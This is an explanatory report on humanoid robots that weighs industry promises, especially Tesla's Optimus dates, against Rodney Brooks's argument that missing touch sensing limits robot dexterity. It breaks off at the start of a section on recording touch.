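# Skepticism about near-term humanoid robots and the risk of a backlash

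## What is a general-purpose humanoid robot, and why build one?

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso and two arms in roughly human proportion. Most humanoids walk on two legs, but some roll. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes one from the Brooklyn company Reflex that stands two meters tall, with multi-jointed arms, pincers for hands and a wheeled pedestal in place of legs. A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks, including new ones, without engineers rebuilding it for each. Brady (2026), in *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*, reports that one customer, Patrick Kelleher, chief executive of the warehouse operator GXO Logistics, wants a machine strong enough to unload a truck and deft enough to sort lipstick. The companies in this field want robots that are both humanoid and general-purpose, though a humanoid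 can be limited to one task and a general-purpose robot could in principle have any shape.

Manipulation means moving or changing objects by physical contact, usually with hands or grippers, such as lifting a box onto a shelf. Dexterity is skill in manipulation, especially with several fingers and with objects that are small, soft or out of sight. Buttoning a shirt cuff with one hand takes a lot of dexterity.

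In teleoperation, a person controls the robot at a distance, either to get a job done or to record movements as training data. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026) describes a simple case from Chinese state television, in which a humanoid copies the gestures of a journalist in a motion-capture suit in real time. Software can also produce the movements, and for this most builders now favor end-to-end learning, which trains one network to go from raw input to final output with few hand-designed steps between. In speech recognition, for example, a network trained this way turns audio into text, and engineers no longer write explicit models of each speech sound.

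A vision-language-action model applies the same approach to robots. It is a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind introduced such models in 2023. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), its head of robotics, Carolina Parada, gives the example of a robot told "I'm thirsty". The model can generate the steps of finding a drink and picking it up, which programmers once had to code by hand. Generalization is success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a test of generalization by the California company Figure, whose robots completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model that Figure trained without its recordings of human behavior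 completed 9%.

The hype cycle is the claim, popularized by the firm Gartner, that expectations for a technology rise to a peak, collapse and then partly recover. Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* reproduces a year-old Gartner chart with humanoids at the very start of the climb and generative AI already past the peak. (Brooks built humanoids at MIT in the 1990s and later sold thousands of robots to factories.) An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. The usual examples come from the 1970s and 1980s. A backlash is a loss of money, trust or permission that reaches beyond the firms whose promises failed. For example, if one maker went bankrupt because its household robot disappointed buyers, that would be an ordinary business failure. It would become a backlash if investors then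 refused to fund any robots, including wheeled warehouse carts.

### From WABOT-1 to the machines of 2026

Four laboratories at Waseda University in Tokyo began work on the first full-scale humanoid, WABOT-1, in 1970 and finished it in 1973. According to Waseda University's *WABOT*, it walked, carried objects in hands with touch sensors, judged distances with artificial eyes and ears, and conversed in Japanese. The group estimated that it had the mental faculty of an eighteen-month-old child. WABOT-2 followed in 1984. It read sheet music and played an electronic organ, and Waseda classed it as a "specialist robot", unlike the versatile WABOT-1. Honda started building walking machines in the late 1980s and unveiled ASIMO in 2000. Boston Dynamics, an MIT spin-off, introduced Atlas in 2013. Engineers in those years calculated each movement using a simplified model of the robot's body. The results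 were fragile, and humanoids of that period fell over constantly. A bulky, halting Atlas took second place at the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency.

Reinforcement learning has since replaced the equations. A neural network learns by trial and error, over many simulated runs, to turn sensor readings into balanced movement. New motors made this practical. People had tried reinforcement learning before, Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine, but with conventional motors the robot broke whenever the network made a mistake. Kim pioneered springy electric motors for legged robots, which absorb the shock and began to replace heavy hydraulics in 2016. Vision-language-action models then let robots plan several steps from an instruction. Atlas can now move irregular items from bin to bin while a person interferes using a hockey stick. The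 hardware has also become much cheaper. A humanoid in Ludovic Righetti's laboratory at New York University cost about $1 million new in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent Chinese machine costs around $50,000, according to Hindustan Times.

Nine companies come up often. Tesla is developing Optimus and has announced production, though most of the industry's machines are still in labs and showrooms (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). Figure published its home trials in September 2026. 1X makes Neo, a household helper. Agility, a spinout from Oregon State University, makes the warehouse robot Digit and joined the Nasdaq exchange on November 5, 2026. Boston Dynamics, now a Hyundai subsidiary, showed the production version of Atlas in January and since September has been training it on tasks such as parts sorting at Hyundai's plant near Savannah, Georgia. Apptronik makes Apollo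 and in November signed a letter of intent with GXO that could cover up to 1,000 robots over four years, according to *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). The large Chinese makers include Unitree, whose shares rose more than 400% on their first day of trading in August, and AgiBot of Shanghai, which runs a "data factory" where people teleoperate robots through tasks in settings such as a mock convenience store. UBTech, of Shenzhen, makes the Walker series. Entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

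### The case for the human shape

Stairs, door handles, shelves and screwdrivers are designed for the human body. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, summarized the argument that a working humanoid could therefore be a "drop-in replacement" that uses the same rooms and tools as a person. A factory owner would not have to rebuild the production line around it. This matters most to small manufacturers that change products often. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* explains that ordinary robotic arms cannot adapt directly after a tool change, so people at these firms still load and unload the machines by hand.

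Another argument for humanoids is scale. Figure's chief executive, whom Brooks quotes, describes a choice between millions of types of robot for unique tasks and one humanoid that can do them all. Andy Wu of Harvard Business School has a low opinion of the humanoid shape as engineering, but in an interview with Farrar (2026) he explained how it could still succeed. A smartphone is far more complex than a barcode scanner yet much cheaper, because factories make more than a billion smartphones a year. Humanoids could likewise undercut simpler robots if makers sold millions or tens of millions annually, and Wu expects that only household buyers could push sales that high. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan. Sales volume is still far below what Wu describes, and City News Service cites a forecast of 62,500 Chinese shipments in 2026.

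The newest argument for the human form is about training data. Neural networks need examples, and people have filmed themselves doing almost everything. Figure maintains that a humanoid's viewpoint and joints are similar enough to a person's for skills to transfer directly from everyday human video. Tesla has reportedly taken a similar approach, having workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. A wheeled robot with a suction cup could learn much less from such footage. Brooks accepts that the companies are serious about this approach but thinks it will fail for dexterous work, because video doesn't record touch.

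### The case for wheels, grippers and special-purpose machines

Biswas does not endorse the drop-in argument for today's machines, because it presupposes a functioning humanoid. In November 2026, Biswas said that none exists. Stairs and doors are much of the reason for giving robots legs, but even leading humanoids may not handle them reliably. In March 2026, Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst, a founder of Agility, and Scott Kuindersma, recently of Boston Dynamics, whether their flagship robots could handle any staircase or doorway. Hurst answered, "Not reliably," and Kuindersma did not think the problem was totally solved either.

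Balancing on two legs also makes simple jobs harder, such as picking up a block and putting it somewhere else. A wheeled base stays stable, so the software can plan the job as a sequence of positions. On two legs, the software also has to account for forces, velocities and accelerations, which makes planning more complex. Wu thinks wheels or four legs are almost always better and cheaper than two legs.

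Most robot hands are also simple. Brooks writes that the parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that move together and apart, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the dominant robot hand. The German firm Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups handle much of the rest, especially parcels. Brooks adds that soft shipping packages and suction grippers have evolved together because the combination is faster than any other method. This is a problem for the claim that robots must fit a world made for people, because businesses will change the package to suit a simple machine if the machine is cheap enough.

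A robot built for versatility can be slower at a given task. At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese manufacturer of wheel-hub bearings, humanoids from Leju Robotics need 35 to 40 seconds to load a part. A skilled worker needs about 15 seconds, and fixed robotic arms can work in cycles as short as 10. ZhaoFeng uses the humanoids anyway and is trying to get them to match the worker's speed.

Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, suggests that generality might come from many differently shaped robots working together instead of from one robot. Brooks predicts that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots called "humanoids", but they will have wheels, one to three arms, and often grippers instead of hands. He has a commercial interest in this prediction, as his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to answer investors who thought two-legged machines would soon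 make them obsolete. Part of the prediction has already come true, since Reflex's robot fits it and GXO works with humanoids on wheels as well as on legs.

A special-purpose machine is the better purchase today for a job that a buyer can specify in advance and that stays the same for years, and few engineers in this debate, if any, dispute this. The natural market for humanoids is work that changes too often, or comes in quantities too small, to justify a dedicated machine.

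### Why it all rests on manipulation

Most of that remaining work requires hands. A robot that can climb to the workbench but cannot do the worker's tasks there cannot replace the worker. The employer would have to simplify the tasks first, and then a cheaper wheeled robot with a gripper could do them. So without something close to human manipulation, the argument from buildings and tools fails. The argument from scale fails too, because no one will buy millions of robots that can do only a few things.

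Brooks and the companies agree on this. Brooks calls the point "not at all controversial" among proponents, and Figure's published master plan puts human-like manipulation between building the body and putting it to work. Customers see it similarly. A week after a robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing beat Usain Bolt's 100-meter record, Kelleher told Brady about a different advance, a robot hand that can spread its fingers and close them again, which Kelleher expects to be "game-changing". But Brooks calls the belief that humanoids will match people at manual work any time within decades "pure fantasy thinking", while many in the industry expect it in a few years.

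A robot needs full human skill to be general-purpose. A company can earn money with a less skilled robot if it finds objects that are easy to hold. Kuindersma thinks robots will need much better control of force before they are useful everywhere, but grants that many useful tasks don't require it.

### Demonstration, pilot and deployment

Plastic totes, the rigid bins that warehouses use to move goods, are among the easy objects for a robot to handle. Digit's work with them illustrates the difference between a demonstration, a pilot and a deployment, which are often confused. In a demonstration, a company shows a robot working once. A pilot is a trial at a customer's site. A deployment is routine paid work that the customer relies on. Going from a demonstration to a deployment is hard because building a robot that does a task once is far easier than building one that does it hundreds of times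 a day for years.

GXO's use of Agility's humanoid robot Digit is a commercial deployment rather than a demonstration. GXO started a pilot at its warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, in late 2023 and signed a multi-year agreement in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Digit takes totes from small mobile robots and places them on conveyors, while Agility's software coordinates the handoff. GXO pays for the robots as a service. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, as saying the company was already receiving monthly revenue from the deal. Agility said that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes by November 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

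The work is paid and routine, so it can fairly be called a deployment. How much GXO relies on it is less clear. Nexithon Technologies found that Agility's own slides from October 2026 list three robots at GXO. Neither Agility nor GXO has published how many totes a robot moves per hour. Spread evenly over the seventeen months from the contract to the announcement, 100,000 totes is roughly 200 a day for the whole site. At half a minute per tote, that is less than two hours' work. GXO repeated the 100,000 figure in October 2026, so the pace since the announcement is unknown.

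GXO nevertheless plans to put Digit into two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, starting in early 2027. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that the companies have not disclosed how many robots will go there or what GXO will pay. Kelleher has said that GXO has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

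## What have industry leaders promised, and which dates have passed?

Kelleher's forecast of a couple of years is cautious for this industry. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been giving dates for the humanoid robot Optimus since 2021. Most of the dates that have passed were wrong, a few were right, and the main remaining ones fall around the end of 2027. Tesla is the best documented case because other executives have made fewer and usually vaguer promises.

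### Optimus from 2021 to 2025

Tesla had no robot to show when Musk announced the project in August 2021, so a dancer in a robotic bodysuit came on stage instead. Musk said a prototype would probably follow the next year, and it did, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. In April 2022 Musk hoped to start production in 2023, but production did not start that year.

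In April 2024, Musk said Optimus would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and that Tesla might sell it to outside customers by the end of 2025. *Tesla’s humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* (Morris, 2024) reports that he postponed both dates in July, saying Tesla would have "genuinely useful" robots for its own use in 2025 and would "hopefully" reach high production for other companies in 2026.

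Musk hedged his best-known target, 10,000 robots in 2025, more than its reputation suggests. On the January 2025 earnings call, he said that Tesla's internal plan called for roughly 10,000, that Tesla would probably miss that number, and that he was confident several thousand would be doing useful things by December. Fortune (2025), which printed the transcript, gave the aim as several thousand. It seems fairer to hold Musk to the lower figure, which Tesla also missed.

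Fortune (2025) reported from a staff meeting in March that Musk planned ten "legions" of Optimus robots for 2026. A Roman legion had about 5,000 men, so ten would be about 50,000 robots. *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target* (Sun, 2025) lists the same goal for 2026, up from 5,000 in 2025. By October 2025, Musk hoped only to begin mass production by the end of 2026.

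On the January 2026 earnings call, Musk described Optimus as still in research and development. The robots had done some basic factory tasks, but they were there mostly to learn, and Tesla was not using them in any material way. IBTimes Australia gave a more favorable account, in which Musk counted several hundred units. Even that would be a small fraction of the several thousand useful robots forecast a year earlier.

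### Production begins, deliveries recede

The Hans India's *Tesla Accelerates Optimus Robot Rollout* lists new dates from January 2026: an unveiling of the third version (V3) in the first quarter, mass production before the end of the year, and shipments to customers in 2027. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Musk said Tesla planned to sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. Tesla did not unveil V3 in the first quarter. Musk then said that production at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, would start in late July or August.

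Musk was more accurate about the speed of production. In January he warned that early output would be "agonizingly slow", as Fortune (2026) reported, and in July he said production would be "extremely slow at first, as everything is new". He said on the second-quarter call that Optimus was the hardest product Tesla had ever had to scale, according to AllMind's transcript. If one breaks down in the field, he said, the customer has to carry a 70-kilogram robot out "like a body".

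Tesla announced on October 21 that production had begun at Fremont, on a line sized for a million robots a year. That was about two months later than Musk's summer date. Molla's *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla’s shareholder meeting* recorded a broader promise in November 2025, that Optimus would go into production in 2026. Tesla kept that promise if any production at all counts, but nobody outside the company can tell how many robots it is making. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla's own table describes Fremont as being in its "initial ramp", and that the company gave neither a unit count nor a price.

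Musk used the earnings call the same day to say what was still wrong with the robot. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the list had three parts:

- **The AI.** Tesla is still working through problems with the architecture of the software. It also has no fleet of robots in use to supply data, as its cars do, and plans to build one for training.
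- **The electromechanical design.** An Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware, and Musk agreed that it was the main issue. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and unlike skin they don't heal.
- **Reliability.** The robot must not wear out after a month of use. Tesla's engineers have particular doubts about the custom gears.

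Musk expects Tesla to solve these problems around the end of 2027 and to start delivering Optimus to other companies at about the same time, beginning with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. That leaves little or no time between fixing the robot and shipping it. A gear meant to last for years needs a long test, and engineers need time to redesign it if it fails. The schedule works only if nothing important goes wrong in the last few months, which is doubtful for a product that Tesla calls the hardest it has ever built.

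### What Musk said on December 3

News accounts of Tesla's annual meeting in Austin on December 3, 2026, differ on what Musk promised, but they give the same quarter for production at scale. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports that Musk expects a useful robot to be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027.

Reports on Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting differ on who will get its Optimus robots. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year. According to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report, the first outside deliveries will go to industry around the end of 2027, and homes will follow as output grows. 24.kg's *Человекоподобные роботы будут приносить Tesla 80 процентов выручки*, a Russian-language report, has the fullest version of Musk's remark.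 He said that everyone would want their own C-3PO, and that he tells the many friends who ask where they can get an Optimus that it will probably be in about a year.

That anecdote about impatient friends is thin support for a household launch date. Hale (2026) points out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk had already given the same date for production at scale in October. The most reasonable reading is that nothing changed on December 3. Industrial customers come first, at the end of 2027, and households have no firm date.

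Before Musk spoke, Tesla's general counsel told shareholders that forward-looking statements reflected the company's view on that day only, and that Tesla accepted no duty to update them, according to the transcript in 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). This disclaimer is standard at shareholder meetings, but it is still worth heeding for anyone planning around an Optimus date.

### Nvidia, Figure, 1X and AgiBot

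Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips and software to much of the humanoid industry and so benefits whichever maker wins. In March 2025 he said that wide use of humanoids in factories was less than five years away, meaning by early 2030. In January 2026 he went further and said he expected robots with some human-level abilities that year. That prediction is hard to get wrong because it covers only "some" abilities, and robots could already walk and balance tolerably well.

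Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said in February 2025 that the company would begin early "alpha" tests in homes that year. He had also said he saw a path to 100,000 robots over four years. Figure did not publish its home trials until September 2026. An alpha test has no agreed threshold, so a company can count a single robot in an employee's home as one.

1X opened orders for Neo in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with first deliveries to American homes due in 2026. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot around the time of the launch, a person was teleoperating it for every task. 1X was open about this, and said owners could book sessions in which an employee would see through Neo's cameras and control it to do chores it hadn't learned. The company did not tie its delivery date to any level of autonomy, so a Neo could arrive on time and still need a remote operator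 for much of the housework.

The Shanghai company AgiBot set a simpler target and came close to meeting it. It planned to build up to 5,000 robots in 2025, but did not promise that they would replace anyone. That December, it announced that it had built its 5,000th robot. The count included wheeled models and went back to the company's earliest machines, so the figure for 2025 alone was somewhat lower at that point.

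| Who | Said in | Promise | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Tesla | August 2021 | A prototype | 2022 | Kept |
| Musk | April 2022 | Start of production | 2023 | Missed |
| Musk | April 2024 | Optimus at work in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Missed; no material use by January 2026 |
| Musk | April 2024 | Possible sales to outside customers | End of 2025 | Missed; now around the end of 2027 |
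| Musk | January 2025 | Plan for 10,000 robots, confidence in several thousand | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | March 2025 | Ten "legions", or about 50,000 robots | 2026 | Scaled down in October 2025 |
| Musk | November 2025 | Optimus goes into production | 2026 | Kept, at an undisclosed rate |
| Musk | January 2026 | Unveiling of V3 | First quarter of 2026 | Missed |
| Musk | January 2026 | Mass production | End of 2026 | Early production only; scale now due in late 2027 |
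| Musk | January 2026 | Sale to the public | End of 2027 | Open; industrial buyers now come first |
| Huang, Nvidia | March 2025 | Wide use of humanoids in factories | Early 2030 | Open |
| Huang | January 2026 | Robots with some human-level abilities | 2026 | Too vague to score |
| Adcock, Figure | Early 2025 | A path to 100,000 robots | Early 2029 | Open |
| Adcock | February 2025 | Alpha tests in homes | 2025 | Too vague to score; trials in 30 homes published in September 2026 |
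| 1X | October 2025 | First Neo deliveries to homes | 2026 | One delivery by December 31 is enough to keep it |
| AgiBot | 2025 | Up to 5,000 robots | 2025 | Roughly kept |

The promises that came true were about building something, while most of those that failed required the robots to be useful or Tesla to build thousands of them. In April 2024, the promised date for outside sales of Optimus was about twenty months away. Thirty months later, in October 2026, it was still about fourteen months away.

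### How the wording lets a target move

Musk promised mass production of Optimus before the end of 2026. In October Tesla announced production on its "high-volume lines", but that could mean one robot a day or 20,000 a week, because "high-volume" describes what the lines could one day make. Hale notes that Tesla's report has only a dash where the Optimus capacity should be. Tesla also wrote that its manufacturing process was already "suitable for a commercial product", but Musk told analysts the same day that parts of the design were still changing.

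News reports can make a loose date even more definite. Musk said reaching 20,000 robots a week would probably take at least a year, perhaps somewhat longer, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reported this as an aim of 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. If Tesla reaches that rate in mid-2028, many readers will think Musk broke a promise, even though his original estimate allowed for it.

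"Useful" is even less clearly defined. Musk expected useful robots in 2025, then several thousand robots doing useful things by the end of that year, and now expects a "very useful" robot in late 2027. He never specified the tasks, the number of hours or the error rate, so Tesla can decide for itself when its robots count as useful.

The intended buyer has also changed, though the target date has not. The promise in Davos was to sell to the public by the end of 2027. By October, it was to sell to companies with dangerous or repetitive work around the end of 2027. A reader who follows only the dates would miss that the promise no longer covered households.

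The next deadline, a minor one, is almost due. In October Musk promised a video within a month or two of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance, so Tesla Mag's *Optimus* lists it for the end of 2026. The promise should be easy to keep, because Tesla can film as many attempts as it likes. At the December meeting, Musk himself called demonstrating a robot relatively easy compared with getting it to work reliably for long periods away from its engineers.

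### What the banks forecast

Executives often cite investment banks to support their schedules, but the best-known bank forecasts are much slower than Musk's. Goldman Sachs estimated in February 2024 that the market for humanoids would reach $38 billion in 2035, six times its previous estimate, with shipments of 1.4 million robots. If Tesla's Fremont line reaches the rate Musk hopes for around 2028, it alone would make about 70% of that number every year. Tesla's planned Texas factory has a long-term target of 10 million a year.

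In spring 2025, Morgan Stanley made a larger, longer-range forecast of a $5 trillion annual market by 2050, with about a billion humanoids in use. The bank expected adoption to stay fairly slow until the mid-2030s and then speed up. On the January 2025 call, Musk put the long-term revenue from Optimus alone at more than $10 trillion, over twice what Morgan Stanley expects for the entire industry in 2050.

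### Why optimists think the dates are realistic

The most important argument is an analogy with language models. Chatbots were poor for years. Then companies trained much larger networks on much more text, using broadly the same method each time, and within a few years chatbots were good enough for hundreds of millions of people. Huang said in January 2025 that robotics was about to have its "ChatGPT moment", and in January 2026 that the moment had arrived. If robot models improve along a similar curve, a robot's trouble handling a shirt today is a poor guide to what it will do in two years, and forecasts that extend the past decade's progress in a straight line will be far too pessimistic.

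Cheaper parts are the second reason. Goldman Sachs found that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen 40% in about a year, when its analysts had expected 15% to 20%. Unitree's prices have fallen even faster since. Tesla says the cost of building Optimus is heading toward that of its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that sells for $29,990. Musk has talked of pricing Optimus between $20,000 and $30,000.

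Much of the saving comes from Chinese supply chains. Electric cars and humanoids both need batteries, motors, sensors and precise metal parts, and Chinese factories already make these in enormous quantities for cars. Tesla also depends on Chinese suppliers. In September it certified three of them, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce Optimus components, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

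Humanoid joints use harmonic reducers, which don't come ready-made from the car industry. These compact gear sets turn the fast spin of a small motor into slow, strong movement. 克雷西 (2026), in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台*, calculates that a million Optimus robots would need 14 million of them, about six times current annual world output. On those figures, that output would supply fewer than 170,000 robots a year, even if no other buyer got any reducers. Musk answered at the December meeting that Tesla is inventing faster ways to cut gears, some of them more than ten times as efficient as existing methods.

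Optimists also point to rising output. AgiBot's 5,000 robots and the forecast of 62,500 Chinese shipments in 2026 would have sounded absurd in 2022. Musk describes the growth of Optimus as an S curve, with a long, slow start followed by a steep climb. Many products have spread this way, but the slow starts of products that never took off also fit the beginning of an S curve.

Musk also has a financial reason to name early dates. EVwire reports that the pay award Tesla's shareholders approved for him in November 2025 includes a milestone of one million Optimus robots. Missing dates doesn't help him reach that milestone, but the award also requires Tesla's market value to rise from about $1.1 trillion to $8.5 trillion, and investors will pay that much only if they expect a great deal from products that barely exist yet. At the December meeting, Musk guessed that Optimus, from which Tesla currently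 reports no revenue, might eventually bring in 80% of the company's total.

Optimists are probably right to expect a lot of humanoids, given cheap parts, Chinese suppliers and rising output. But these are weak reasons to expect robots that can do most manual work, because a factory can turn out a clumsy robot as quickly as a skilled one. Predictions that humanoids will soon have the necessary skill rest almost entirely on an analogy with language models, which didn't have to handle physical objects.

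## Why might robot hands be the main obstacle?

Brooks wrote his September 2025 essay against that analogy. He accepts that neural networks learned speech, images and language far better than he and most other researchers expected. He thinks hands are different, and his argument has five steps:

1. End-to-end learning succeeded in three fields: turning speech into text, labeling images and generating language.
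2. In each field, engineers already had a good way to capture the signal and encode it before the learning began.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.
4. Human dexterity depends on touch.
5. So companies that train robots on video of people's hands are collecting the wrong data.

Most builders train the network to learn a policy, which maps the robot's current sensor readings to its next movement. Brooks also questions whether the network should learn this, because he thinks people using their hands often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

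If he is right, more video and more computing power will not produce useful hands.

### What speech, images and text had in common

His clearest example is speech-to-text, where software processes the microphone signal before the system learns from it. The software typically boosts the high frequencies, which help to distinguish consonants, then cuts the signal into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands. Much of this processing comes from twentieth-century telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs so that they could fit more calls on a wire. Image labeling also benefited from earlier research. Its networks treat a cat in the corner of a picture the same way as a cat in the middle, a design that Kunihiko Fukushima based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.

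Brooks's argument fits text less well. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). But a program picks the tokens by counting how often they occur, and training sets the numbers, so engineers put little knowledge of language into either step. His stronger point is that people invented writing itself to carry language across time and distance.

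In all three fields, a person can do the task from the recording alone, whether that means following a phone call, recognizing a cat in a photograph or understanding a letter. This suggests a test for robots. If a person can do a job seeing only what the robot's cameras see, the images hold enough information for that job, and a network could in principle learn it from them.

Teleoperation comes close to testing a robot's hardware separately from its software, because a person controls the robot, and the results are mixed. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" with a human brain in control, and that people who blame the hardware are making excuses. *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) gives his view some support. It presents a five-fingered hand that can form 28 of the 33 standard human grasps,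 and operators used it to pick up things as thin as a dollar bill.

Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the limits of teleoperation. Teleoperators get no good information about force and struggle to do more with the fingers than open and close them, and Holson guesses from videos that they are accurate to between one and three centimeters. People can fold towels by teleoperation despite these limits, so Holson proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of fifteen harder tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Physical Intelligence had won the contest by early 2026, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, though a contest win is still only a demonstration.

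### Can a hand manage without touch?

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force.

Brooks illustrates what the fingertips contribute with two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the task takes about four times as long. She grabs at the box repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and fumbles the next one into position before she lights it. She had lost only part of her sense of touch, since she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles.

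A commenter on the essay who signed only as "Oliver" drew a different lesson from the videos. The woman had relied on her fingertips all her life, yet she found a way to do without them in about 20 seconds. He expected that with more attempts she would become about as good without them as with them. He wrote that his own group gets robust manipulation from soft hands without any sensing. The commenter is almost certainly Oliver Brock, who directs the Robotics and Biology Laboratory at TU Berlin, which has published that result.

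*RBO Hand 3* (Puhlmann, Harris and Brock, 2022) presents a robot hand with air-filled silicone fingers. In *Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation*, Bhatt, Sieler and colleagues (2022) programmed this hand without sensors, a model of the object or machine learning. They moved the sliders of a mixing board, each of which controlled the air in one part of the hand, until the fingers turned a cube. Then they saved the sequence of postures and replayed it. They expected the replay to fail, but after some fine-tuning the hand turned a Rubik's cube 140 times in a row before dropping it. The same sequence worked on seven objects, and at durations from 0.8 seconds to over a minute.

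The method works because the soft fingers do mechanically what would otherwise require sensors and software. They close around the cube and push it to nearly the same place each time, even if it starts a few centimeters off. The method fails if the cube starts too far away. It also fails with pyramids, spheres and objects too small for the thumb to reach.

So a hand can do without touch when someone can plan its movement in advance for an object of roughly known size and shape. Brooks gives a good counterexample in the task of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, telling the objects apart by feel and pulling out the right one. Brock would probably not dispute it. He says in his comment that sensing will ultimately matter, and his laboratory had already put strain sensors on the same soft hand in *Dexterous Soft Hands Linearize Feedback-Control for In-Hand Manipulation* (2023).

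Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that, judging from videos, her dexterity is very different from other people's and well below what factory jobs require. She has had a lifetime to practice, so her case counts somewhat against Brock's guess about the matches, although she presumably lacks feeling in much more than her fingertips.

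Robots can also make up for poor touch by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compared this to moving a chair with a car. At low speed, the driver only has to steer precisely and can ignore the force. Quanta Magazine gives this as part of the reason Atlas grasps auto parts so slowly. A reader asked Brooks whether slow robots might be good enough, since they can work around the clock. Brooks answered that speed was not his point, because current approaches won't learn the tasks at all. But if slow movement removes the need for touch in some tasks, a robot trained on video might learn to do those tasks slowly.

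### The objection from language models

One reader pointed out that language models became fluent from text alone, which many skeptics had thought impossible. The skeptics had argued that a machine would need grounding, the connection people make between words and things, feelings and actions when they learn a language. If language models could become fluent without grounding, perhaps a robot could become dexterous from enough video without a sense of touch.

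Brooks did not reply to this comment, but his essay contains most of an answer. He concedes that language models succeeded without the grounding everyone had expected them to need. But a language model takes in the same text as a human reader, and its output is also text. A video of a hand leaves out pressure, which is part of what a robot has to produce. Kuindersma likewise told Quanta Magazine that many of the signals needed for intelligent control of force are missing from video and human demonstrations.

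The objection is a good reason to be cautious about saying what a network can't learn, but it doesn't show that video is enough. Video contains indirect evidence of force, such as a sponge flattening under a thumb, and a large network might learn to use it. But a camera can't record what fingers feel inside a pocket. Parada told Quanta Magazine that Google DeepMind had been surprised how far robots could get by learning only to move between poses. Even with an internet's worth of such data, Parada thinks robots would very likely need something more, since a person opening a bottle feels it resist.

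Brooks defends a narrower conclusion than his title, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, suggests. When a reader proposed infrared, ultrasound and other substitutes for touch, he answered that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras, as Tesla and Figure had promised to do. Figure may have since changed its approach, because Sacra's market profile, *Hardware-Software Co-Design Enables Dexterity*, lists palm cameras and touch sensors among the changes to its robot. The profile also mentions that 1X is building touch sensing into Neo. If a company trains on video first and adds touch later, the video is still useful but incomplete.

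### Recording touch

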